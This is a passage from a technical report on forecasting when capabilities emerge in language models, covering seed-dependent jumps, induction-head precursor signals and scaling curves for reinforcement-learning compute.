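These limits apply to forecasts that use only a model's scores at different scales. Some methods described earlier avoid the problem by changing the curve. Finetuning moves the threshold to weaker models, which lowers d in the formula. A finer measure can make a sharp break smoother, which raises f. A developer that lags behind a competitor may also be able to use the competitor's results from beyond the break.

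Knowledge of the task can also help. On small versions of sparse parity, Barak and colleagues found that the number of training steps before the jump grew roughly as a power of n, with a higher power for larger k. A developer could measure when the jump comes for strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits and estimate it for 40 while the 40-bit curve was still flat. The estimate might be too early, because the power increased on larger versions. Barak and colleagues also found quantities inside the network that changed steadily during training, long before the loss or the error rate began to improve.

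## Hundreds of runs at the same size: jumps that depend on the random seed

Caballero and colleagues averaged more than 1,000 runs for each point on their curve for four-digit addition. If an average score is 50 percent, every run may get half the answers right, or half the runs may get everything right and the other half nothing. The difference matters to a developer that trains one large model, because it gets only one run. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks at each size and looked at the runs individually.

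### Counting and adding past the training length

In their counting task, the network receives two numbers and writes every number from the first to the second. In their addition task, it adds two long numbers and writes the sum backwards, with labels that help it line up the digits. Both tasks test whether the network has learned a rule that works at any length. The counting networks were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. The addition networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40.

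Zhao and colleagues used 250 seeds per size for counting and 200 for addition. They varied the size by adding layers (depth) and by adding attention heads to each layer (width). An attention head is a part of the network that fetches information from earlier in the text.

At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer inputs and one that mostly failed on them. Poor learning of the training lengths didn't cause the failures. Single-layer counting networks were almost perfect at 30 numbers, but none could manage 60.

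Connecting the runs that share a seed number gives the usual kind of scaling curve, with one run per size. On the counting task, the two most extreme of the 250 seeds are seed 93, whose curve jumps, and seed 205, whose curve rises almost in a straight line. The same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different shapes, so each curve is a series of independent draws. A curve jumps when one draw comes from the failing group and the next comes from the successful one.

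### Why the most common outcome jumps

Suppose successful runs score 90 percent, failed runs score 5 percent, and the share of successes at four sizes is 40, 45, 55 and 60 percent. The average score rises gradually, from 39 to 43, 52 and 56 percent, but the most common score is 5 percent at the first two sizes and 90 percent at the last two. A researcher who trains one model per size is more likely than not to get the most common score at any given size. If that happens at all four sizes, the researcher sees a jump, although the chance of success rose by only 10 points between the second size and the third.

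The addition results followed this pattern. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average accuracy, the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy and the average score of those runs all changed gradually. The one exception was the step from two layers to three.

An all-or-nothing score could create such a split, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure. For each answer, they took the loss on the token the network predicted worst, then averaged these losses over the test. Mistakes are rare, so an average over all tokens would have hidden them. The runs still fell into two groups on this measure.

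The chance of success can jump or reverse direction. As the counting networks got wider at a fixed depth, the share of successful runs fell before it recovered, although the successful runs kept improving. A developer who had seen only the fall would have wrongly forecast a further decline. In a third task, networks learned to turn English statements into questions, and the training data allowed either the correct grammatical rule or a simpler wrong one. Raising the share of sentences that favour the correct rule to 10 percent made even the average over 80 seeds jump from near zero to about 80 percent.

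### The Qwen2.5 experiment

Pretraining a language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They did this with 80 random seeds for each mixture.

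| MMLU share of the training mixture | MMLU accuracy of the 80 models with 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 5% | most near 0% |
| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| above 20% | all around 25% or above |

Guessing gives 25 percent on MMLU, so a score near zero means the model failed to give valid answers. The runs therefore split mostly by whether the model had learned to answer in the required format. Learning the format also seems to explain the sudden rise in the OLMo models' scores on lettered questions. Only the models above 25 percent had also recovered some of the knowledge.

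The split at the 10 percent share persisted when they measured the loss on the answers instead of accuracy, and a statistical test for more than one peak gave p < 0.001. At the 5 percent share, the loss showed groups that were not visible in the near-zero accuracies. The distribution of the models' loss on the general training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak.

All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25 percent or above at the 10 percent share, and the split appeared at much lower shares. The larger models also made five passes through the data, while the smaller ones made two, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

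Partial resetting only approximates independent pretraining. The 80 models shared all the pretrained weights that weren't reset, so fully independent runs might vary more. But a damaged model has to relearn a format from a short period of training, which may make failure more common than in normal pretraining. The experiment shows that splits can occur in a real language model, but its success rates probably don't apply to normal pretraining.

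Independent runs do exist for smaller models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used public Pythia models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The skill also appeared at different training steps for different seeds, and on average earlier in larger models. The probability of the correct token jumped too, so the scoring rule didn't cause the jumps.

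These are elementary skills, and Baherwani and colleagues judged most of them from a single prompt each. Ten seeds are also too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. If 26 percent of runs failed, all ten would still succeed 5 percent of the time.

### The smallest size that ever works

A researcher who trains one model per size may mistake the smallest model that succeeds for the smallest that can learn the task. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the minimum capacity, which is the smallest size at which any run succeeds, from the size at which success becomes the most common outcome. For addition, the minimum capacity was three layers in networks with eight heads per layer, or two heads per layer in networks with six layers. Success became the most common outcome at a larger size.

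The minimum capacity is useful to a forecaster for two reasons. A single success proves that this kind of network, trained in this way, can learn the task, which a flat curve can't show. The minimum capacity is also smaller than the size at which a typical single-run curve jumps, and from that capacity upwards the forecaster can measure and extrapolate the success rate.

Finding it takes many runs, just as measuring a low pass rate takes many samples. If 5 percent of runs succeed, a developer needs about 60 runs to be fairly sure of seeing at least one success. Even 200 failures in 200 runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5 percent, so the measured minimum depends partly on how many seeds the developer tries. Running this many seeds is practical for the addition networks, each of which trains within six hours on one graphics processor, but not for large language models.

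The minimum capacity is also hard to predict from smaller models, because every run at smaller sizes failed and the successful group then appeared abruptly. A single number can't always describe this minimum, since no amount of extra width helped the one-layer counting networks. Repeating runs helps a developer anticipate when success will become common, but gives little warning of when it will first be possible.

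### A threshold that is itself random

Suppose a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, and the chance of success rises with size from 5 to 95 percent. The chances at the first three sizes are 5, 20 and 50 percent. The developer takes the smallest size that succeeds as the threshold. The probability that this is the third size is the probability that the first two runs fail and the third succeeds, or 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.38.

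| Size | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that the first success comes at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

In the remaining 0.4 percent of cases, all five runs fail. If each size takes ten times the compute of the one before, the developer has a 19 percent chance of placing the threshold at the second size and a 30 percent chance of placing it at the fourth, which takes 100 times as much compute. Two developers who ran the same experiment with different seeds would agree on the threshold only 28 percent of the time. There is also a 27 percent chance that a larger model fails even though a smaller one succeeded. In the other 73 percent of cases, the results look like a clean step, with no sign that its position depended on chance.

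Repeating the runs gives the developer something steadier to extrapolate. With 20 runs at each of the first three sizes, it would see about 1, 4 and 10 successes. An S-shaped curve fitted to these counts correctly predicts a 95 percent chance of success at the fifth size. But the sampling error is large, so a rough 95 percent range for the forecast is about 60 to over 99 percent. With 200 runs per size, the range narrows to between 89 and 98 percent. Both ranges assume that success rates keep following the S-shaped curve, which they wouldn't have done for the wider counting networks.

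However many small runs the developer trains, the forecast for one large run has to give the probability that it succeeds and the score to expect if it does. An average score would hide this difference. If the chance of success is 80 percent, successful runs score 90 percent and failed runs score zero, the average is 72 percent, which no run will score. One failure wouldn't refute such a forecast, so researchers would have to compare many forecasts with their outcomes to judge whether a method's probabilities are accurate.

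### Equal loss and unequal abilities

The Qwen2.5 models' training losses formed one group, but their MMLU losses formed two. Lourie and colleagues write that loss "fully captures capability" as long as the data stay fixed, and they assume this when they compare designs. If they mean that two models with the same loss can always do the same things, these split outcomes are evidence against that claim.

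A weaker claim still holds, that models with equal loss have an equal chance of acquiring each ability. This is enough for choosing between designs, because a design that reaches each loss with less compute also needs less compute to reach a given chance of acquiring an ability, even if a particular run fails to acquire it.

Most of the evidence for the claim can't distinguish the two versions, because it uses averages over many questions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), for instance, reports that runs with different model sizes and different ways of stretching limited data all fell on one curve of average test performance against loss. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of learning each of 10,000 independent skills. Two seeds would produce very different sets of skills, but the share learned would typically vary by only half a percentage point.

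The 50 public Pythia runs are consistent with this. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on standard tests was largely stable across seeds, but that agreement between two seeds' answers to individual questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

The strongest evidence against the strict version comes from *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026). Yang and Park trained 278 small networks, which differed only in their random seeds, on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. They then finetuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. Each finetuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two.

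Accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 percent, and only 15 networks reached 30 percent. Pretraining loss explained 17 percent of the variation in accuracy. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 most accurate, about as many as a random choice would give.

The losses in this experiment varied within a 5 percent band, but accuracy still varied when Yang and Park controlled for loss as closely as they could. They trained two of the poor networks to imitate a good network's internal activity, which raised accuracy to about 28 percent. Imitating the good network's outputs didn't help. The networks therefore differed in a way that couldn't be detected from their loss or ordinary predictions.

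This result also matters for forecasts based on finetuning. Snell and colleagues fitted their law to checkpoints from a single pretraining run. A model trained with a different seed might have responded differently to finetuning and given a different threshold.

### Whether large runs vary as much

Most of these networks are tiny, and the results from larger models are mixed. In the largest set of repeated runs, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, 0.4 on GSM8K and 0.6 on MMLU. But MMLU scores in the lettered format were still at chance in all ten models, so a split between seeds couldn't have shown up yet on that test. When they trained a model with 13 billion parameters for longer, its MMLU score jumped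 after about 800 billion tokens, at roughly seven times the compute of each smaller run. They trained only one model that far. The ten seeds changed only the starting weights, not the order of the data.

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs with 3 billion parameters had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5 percent, although their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on many tests varied greatly between seeds across eight runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, even when the order of the data stayed the same. HellaSwag scores were fairly stable.

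Larger models do become more alike across seeds in some respects. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds give to the next token. Late in training, these probabilities moved closer together in larger models but not in the smallest. They were closer for common words than for rare ones, so the similarity may not extend to rare skills.

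In other experiments, the larger models varied more across seeds. On the question-formation task, three-layer networks all scored around 70 percent, while most six-layer networks reached 100 percent and some scored zero. When Yang and Park finetuned the Pythia models to combine two separately learned facts, accuracy ranged across seeds from 21 to 32 percent at 160 million parameters and from 30 to 54 percent at 410 million.

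These findings are compatible if variation depends less on a model's size than on how close the model is to the threshold for a given skill. Outcomes vary most when the chance of success is near one half. A larger model would then be reliable on skills that smaller models learn only sometimes, but unpredictable on the harder skills it can only just learn, which are the ones a developer most wants to forecast.

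None of the repeated runs described here were at the scale of a leading model. Even the runs with 7 billion parameters each used less than a thirtieth of GPT-3's training compute. Small variation in their average scores is therefore weak evidence that a new ability will appear reliably in a much larger run. Once the larger run has started, the developer may be able to replace the general probability that the ability will appear with a forecast for that run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a signal inside the network that came before the jump in each of 80 runs.

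## Induction heads: signals inside a model before a capability appears

In those 80 runs, the models suddenly became able to continue a repeated sequence, and the signal was a simpler attention pattern that formed first. Scores give almost no warning of a sharp break, as the four-digit addition experiment showed, but a developer could watch for a change inside the network if one happens earlier. Repetition is a good test case because researchers know which parts of the network produce the skill and in what order they form.

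### How an induction head works

Suppose a story mentions a character called Orla Fenwick, and "Orla" appears again a page later. A model can predict "Fenwick" by copying what followed "Orla" the first time, even if the name was not in its training data. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Later work attributes learning from worked examples to a different set of heads.

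A previous-token head in an earlier layer records, at each position, which token came just before. At "Fenwick", it records "Orla". When "Orla" appears again, the induction head in a later layer attends mostly to positions whose recorded token matches the current one. It therefore attends to "Fenwick" and raises the probability that "Fenwick" comes next. A one-layer network can't do this unless it is enormously wide, because the record must exist before the induction head can use it.

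Researchers measure induction by showing the model a sequence of tokens twice, chosen at random so that the model can't rely on memorised phrases. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses sequences of up to 50 tokens. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

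### Why the skill appears abruptly

Neither head is much use for this task without the other. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tested this by switching off single heads in Pythia models. In 32 cases across seven skills, a skill depended on at least two heads. Removing one of them left a median of 17 percent of the skill, whereas 50 to 83 percent would have remained if each head contributed an equal share. All 32 cases fell below their equal-share level. Removing a random head made no difference.

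Dong infers that the last stage of learning depends partly on chance. Partial alignment of the missing parts doesn't reduce the loss, so training can't reinforce alignment until random fluctuations align the parts at the same time.

Baherwani and colleagues tested the role of attention more directly. They took a Pythia checkpoint from just before the model learned to continue a repeated series of numbers, and replaced the attention patterns in 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint had mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

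The previous-token head, the first part of the mechanism, can also form abruptly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer network that learns only to copy the previous token. The network can spread its attention evenly over the whole text or focus it on the previous token. Standard attention uses a function called softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. With softmax, the network switched from the even pattern to the focused one at about 300 training examples, and the loss dropped suddenly. With a simplified linear attention, the focused pattern developed gradually. Forecasters who watch for a previous-token head as an early sign may therefore find that it also appears suddenly.

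### Older evidence of hidden progress

A progress measure is a quantity that tracks a capability's growth while the score is still flat. Barak and colleagues found hidden progress in networks learning sparse parity, and they attribute it to training, which steadily amplifies a very weak signal indicating which bits determine the parity.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Such networks can show delayed generalisation, or grokking, where they first fit their training examples and only much later begin to answer new questions correctly. Nanda and colleagues looked inside the networks for measures of progress during the delay.

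Besides finding hidden progress, forecasters must predict when a capability will appear and avoid predicting capabilities that never do.

### Thirty runs with the same settings

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a July 2026 preprint by Gunner Levi Howe, scores an internal signal on lead time and false alarms. Lead time is the amount of training between a warning and the event it predicts. A false alarm is a warning in a run where the event never happens.

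Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language that contained repeated passages. Howe counted the skill as present once repetition improved a model's predictions on random sequences by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor was a previous-token head in the first layer, which triggered the alarm when its score reached 0.10.

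The alarms came in almost exactly the same order as the runs acquired the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median alarm came 975 steps before the event, or about 15 percent of the training up to the event, and the leads ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps.

A rule based on training loss had the same rank correlation to three decimal places, but a median lead of only 50 steps. In at least one run it triggered 25 steps too late, even though Howe had chosen its loss threshold in hindsight to give it the best chance. The rule mostly detected the skill as it appeared, so a high correlation isn't enough to show that a forecast is useful.

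Howe used the first 15 seeds to set a forecast window of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the event fell inside that window for all 15 remaining seeds. Even without the alarm, anyone who knew the settings could have forecast the event fairly well, since all 30 events fell within 1,750 steps of each other. The precursor narrowed that range to 300 steps.

Howe then fixed the rule and tried it on new configurations.

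| Configuration | Events inside the forecast window | Median lead (steps) | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 15 held-out seeds | 975 (all 30 seeds) | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 | 0 of 3 |

The target was 90 percent coverage. Howe registered the rules in a public code repository before collecting the new data, but no outside body held the registration.

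### Runs in which the skill could not form

Howe designed the blocked runs in the table so that induction could not develop. Some trained on text without repetition, and others had only one layer. The precursor passed the test without repetition easily because, in the original language, a previous-token head was useless in those runs and didn't form.

Howe made the test harder by changing the language so that the best prediction depended on the previous token as well as the current one. A previous-token head now reduced the loss whether or not induction could follow. The simple precursor gave false alarms in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

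A combined signal, which required both a previous-token head and a slight improvement on repeated sequences at the same test, raised no false alarms in the same 10 blocked runs. In 10 runs where the skill did form, the order in which the signal appeared across runs exactly matched the order of the events, and its median lead was 1,900 steps. The slight improvement alone was unreliable, since it briefly gave a false signal in two runs, and in the original language its timing was unrelated to the event's.

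This result matters because ordinary text resembles the altered language. Earlier words nearly always help predict the next one, so a previous-token head is likely to form for reasons unrelated to induction. The combined signal is more promising, but with zero false alarms in 10 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Across all 33 blocked runs in the study, that limit falls to about 9 percent, if those runs resemble the cases a developer would face.

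Dong found another case in which the precursor could be misleading. A network with 70 million parameters was trained on plain text for 3,600 steps, then on a mixture rich in repeated passages. It failed to form an induction head in the next 4,400 steps, even though its previous-token head kept growing stronger. Networks that switched to the mixture earlier had succeeded. Dong attributes the failure to the other heads, which had become committed to different patterns. Resetting the weights that determine where heads attend restored the network's ability to learn induction in all six runs.

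Howe had also seen warning signs fail on grokking. In 466 earlier runs, a forecast using several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning on new seeds, but no warning when the training method changed. Another signal had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed on fresh runs because it had mostly responded to Howe's interventions rather than to the approaching skill.

### A lead that changes with the settings

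The 975-step lead also depended on how fast the network learned. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But the alarm came at a roughly constant fraction of the way to the event. Across 80 runs, the median was 84 percent, with a range of 74 to 90 percent.

Howe therefore replaced the fixed window with a ratio, predicting the event at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This worked in all five runs at a new learning rate, but the forecast is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the original window is 300 steps wide, while the new one runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. That is nearly as wide as the spread of all 30 original runs.

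The ratio also limits how much notice a developer could get. If a skill appeared five months into a training run and the 84 percent figure applied to it, the alarm would come about 24 days before the skill appeared. Nobody has shown that the figure applies to other skills.

### A frozen prediction for six public models

Dong tested a similar ratio on public language models. In five Pythia models, the induction head formed at about 1.241 times the training step at which the previous-token head formed. Dong fixed this ratio and used it to predict when the induction head would form in six more models, five trained on a version of the data without duplicates and one with a billion parameters. All six predictions fell within the 25 percent margin set in advance, with a median error of 5 percent. OLMo-1B, from a different family, had a ratio of 1.244. Howe's median ratio was close, at 1.19, although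 the two studies defined the events differently.

A quicker version of the forecast used one attention score from step 512, 0.36 percent of the way through training. Its median error was 12.8 percent.

The 5 percent figure is less precise than it looks because Dong measured the error against an estimate of when the heads formed, made by interpolating between saved checkpoints. Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, and in the five Pythia series that Howe examined, induction was absent at step 512 and fully present at step 1,000. Other thresholds and ways of interpolating gave median errors between 4.4 and 13 percent.

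The predictions may also have been easy. All five series in Howe's study jumped in the same interval, as expected given their shared batch size and context length. A forecaster could have done reasonably well by assuming the next Pythia model would behave like the last. Dong reports that 200 random heads predicted the timing with an error of 42.5 percent. This shows that the previous-token head predicts the timing better than an arbitrary head does, but not that it predicts better than this simple assumption.

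Aoyama and colleagues turned the assumption into a formula that needs no measurement from the new run:

training steps before induction heads form = T/(B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch, C is the context length in tokens, and T is a fitted constant of about 574,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23 percent but raises the number of tokens by 55 percent. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size had no significant effect. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay induction heads, which agrees with the formula if the delay is measured in tokens but not in steps.

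The formula gives every seed the same forecast for a given batch size and context length. Howe's 30 runs are therefore stronger evidence for the precursor than Dong's six models, because they show that the precursor can predict differences between seeds when all the settings are equal.

Dong's theory is also hard to reconcile with such accurate forecasts. In Dong's experiments on artificial tasks, the waiting times for the hardest skills were nearly memoryless: the time a network had already trained without learning a skill gave almost no information about how much longer it would take. Such waits vary by about as much as their average, so a fixed ratio shouldn't normally predict them to within 5 percent. Dong's explanation is that successive stages in the same run speed up or slow down together. In a separate set of small networks, the durations of successive stages had a correlation of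 0.89.

### The opposing results

Dong presents the six predictions as a counterexample to two other 2026 papers. According to Dong, Lavie and colleagues conclude that emergence in standard attention is "intrinsically unpredictable". They find that the favoured attention pattern changes discontinuously from one pattern to another as training data increase. They also warn that a model that gains capabilities without prior signal could enter a higher risk class before anyone has prepared.

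As Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out, a sharp change isn't necessarily unpredictable. Lavie and colleagues' theory gives the amount of data at which the copying pattern takes over, and training experiments confirmed the transition. The theory covers one simple task for which they knew the right attention pattern, so it doesn't show how to find unknown jumps.

The other opposing result comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who found that timing varied randomly between seeds in the Pythia models. This limits what a developer can know before a run starts, but a precursor might still allow a forecast once the run is under way. Their main experiments didn't test this. Howe's runs also varied with the seed, and the precursor predicted much of that variation.

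However, in one example they examined closely, a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern both appeared between the same two checkpoints, so a developer who tested the model only at those checkpoints would have had no warning from the first pattern. More frequent tests might have shown a gap between the two, or the patterns might have formed almost together.

Induction heads and the skills that use them can appear at different times in training. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned to continue a number sequence earlier on average, while Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no effect on when induction heads form. Both findings can hold if a model can have an induction head for some time before using it well enough to answer a particular prompt. In Dong's measurements, exact copying appeared at about 1.27 times the training step at which the induction head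 formed, and the ability to label new items from a few examples appeared at about five times that step.

### From one run to larger models

Howe and Dong mainly forecast when a skill will appear during a training run that has already begun. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model needs to know whether that model will have a skill that its small models lack, and at what size the skill first appears. A precursor that predicts when a skill will appear within a run may not predict either of these.

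The Pythia model with 70 million parameters formed induction heads near the start of training but never learned Dong's labelling task, even after 143,000 steps. The 160-million-parameter model learned it at around step 12,400, and the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters at around steps 3,900 and 3,800. An alarm based on induction heads would have been false for the 70-million-parameter model, and their presence wouldn't have shown how much larger a model needed to be to learn the task.

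To forecast across model sizes, researchers would first need a precursor they can measure in models too small to have the skill. They would then need to learn how its strength changes with size and how strong it must be for the skill to appear. As with loss thresholds, they usually can't determine that strength until they have seen the skill appear at least once. They would also need blocked runs at several sizes to measure false alarms, and a larger model, left out of the fit, to test the forecast.

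The first requirement is already hard to meet. Induction heads are unusually well understood, but Howe notes that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that progress in explaining how models work internally has lagged behind progress in what they can do.

None of these studies uses an internal precursor in small models to forecast the size at which a missing skill will appear. Howe cites two methods that forecast across model size, PassUntil and the finetuning method, and both rely on task performance. Dong applied a ratio from one group of Pythia models to a larger one, but the prediction still required the larger model's own previous-token head to form first. A developer could use this approach to calibrate an alarm on small models and then monitor a large run. This would help the developer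 decide when to pause the run, but not whether to start it.

Another experiment by Dong comes closer to forecasting across model sizes, although it uses the training data instead of a precursor. Induction heads didn't form within the training budget when repeated passages made up too small a share of the training mixture. The minimum share needed fell from about 27 percent at 70 million parameters to 20 percent at the next size tested and 17 percent at 410 million. Extending Dong's fitted curve suggests that a model would need about 2.8 billion parameters to form induction heads with 10 percent repeated passages. However, the curve is fitted to only three points, and Dong treats its extension to larger models as a hypothesis.

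## Reinforcement learning runs: forecasting the stage after pretraining

Nearly every forecast so far concerns pretraining. Developers now add a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Forecasters can't tell from small pretraining runs alone what this stage will add, and it also affects tasks outside its training set. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

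Reinforcement learning is also using more compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for this stage of R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour.) OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from its reasoning model o1 to the next, o3.

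### A curve for the pass rate

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each of these 16 times, and its average pass rate gave one point on a curve. They fitted this formula to the points:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

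R is the pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B is the steepness of the curve. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the gain takes 81 times as much compute with B = 1 and about 13 times as much with B = 1.7. The curve is a sigmoid when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

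### The 100,000 GPU-hour run

For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and forecast the next 50,000. They left out the first 1,500 because early scores often don't follow the curve. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. The difference is within the 0.02 margin of error they had estimated by repeating a smaller run three times. A power law fitted to the same early data gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score.

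The fitted constants also show how much of the rise was left to predict. The midpoint was 10,909 GPU-hours and the steepness was 1.70, which gives these values:

| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 21 |
| 10,909 | 50 |
| 25,000 | 80 |
| 50,000 | 93 |
| 100,000 | 98 |

The second half of the run added less than 5 percent of the total gain, or at most about 3 percentage points. Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, and used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to forecast its pass rate at 45,000. According to the fitted constants, Scout had already made about 90 percent of its gain by 16,000 GPU-hours. Both forecasts are good evidence that the formula describes how a run levels off, but they don't test whether a developer could have predicted the ceiling from the steep part of the curve.

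### Choices that change the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues mainly wanted to compare training methods without running each one to the end. These four runs show that a method that leads early can level off at lower performance than another.

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 0.645 |
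| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Larger batches and longer answers both slow the model's improvement at first but raise the ceiling on its performance. In an earlier version of the recipe, computing the output layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and changing the loss function also raised it by a large margin. Other choices mostly changed how fast the model improved, including how to average the loss over answers, how to normalise the rewards and whether to penalise long answers.

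This division depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed components from their final recipe one at a time, the ceiling stayed within the margin of error, even without the higher precision or the new loss function. A developer therefore can't assume that a change that raised the ceiling in one recipe will raise it in another.

Some runs also broke down. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers ran past the length limit. The formula's curve can only rise and level off, so it can't forecast these breakdowns.

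### Estimating the ceiling before the curve bends

Well below the midpoint, the formula is approximately

R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

A high ceiling with a late midpoint then gives almost the same scores as a low ceiling with an early midpoint. The same problem arises with the size and location of a break. The table shows two invented runs with B = 1.7.

| GPU-hours | Gain in points: ceiling 30 above the start, midpoint 10,000 | Gain in points: ceiling 60 above the start, midpoint 15,000 |
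|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 15.0 | 20.1 |
| 100,000 | 29.4 | 57.7 |

One run will end up with twice the gain of the other, but at 5,000 GPU-hours they differ by about one point, and a slight difference in steepness could hide even that. So the developer can't in practice estimate the ceiling until the curve has begun to flatten.

Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two training runs. One was the sigmoid, and the other was a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted closely, and the curves were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the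 sigmoid had predicted.

The forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to scores on problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is an easier test of a forecast.

### When every answer fails

In Khatri and colleagues' runs, the pass rate rose quickly from the start, but a model that never succeeds may not improve at all. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model answers each problem several times, and the update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. If every answer fails, all the rewards equal the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

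If the pass rate is 1 in 10,000 and the model gives 16 answers per problem, the chance of at least one success on a problem is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16 percent. With 48 problems per training step, about 93 percent of steps contain no success. Once the pass rate reaches 1 in 100, about 15 percent of problems have at least one success, or about seven per step. Every improvement therefore gives the model more to learn from, and a long flat stretch in performance can end in a steep rise. Sampling more answers per problem would help, but at very low pass rates it takes a lot of compute.

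*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives this pattern mathematically for training on a mix of short and long tasks. The model masters the shorter tasks first. If the next tasks are much longer, their reward stays near zero for a long time, then rises rapidly once successes become frequent enough to notice.

### A plateau of 450 steps

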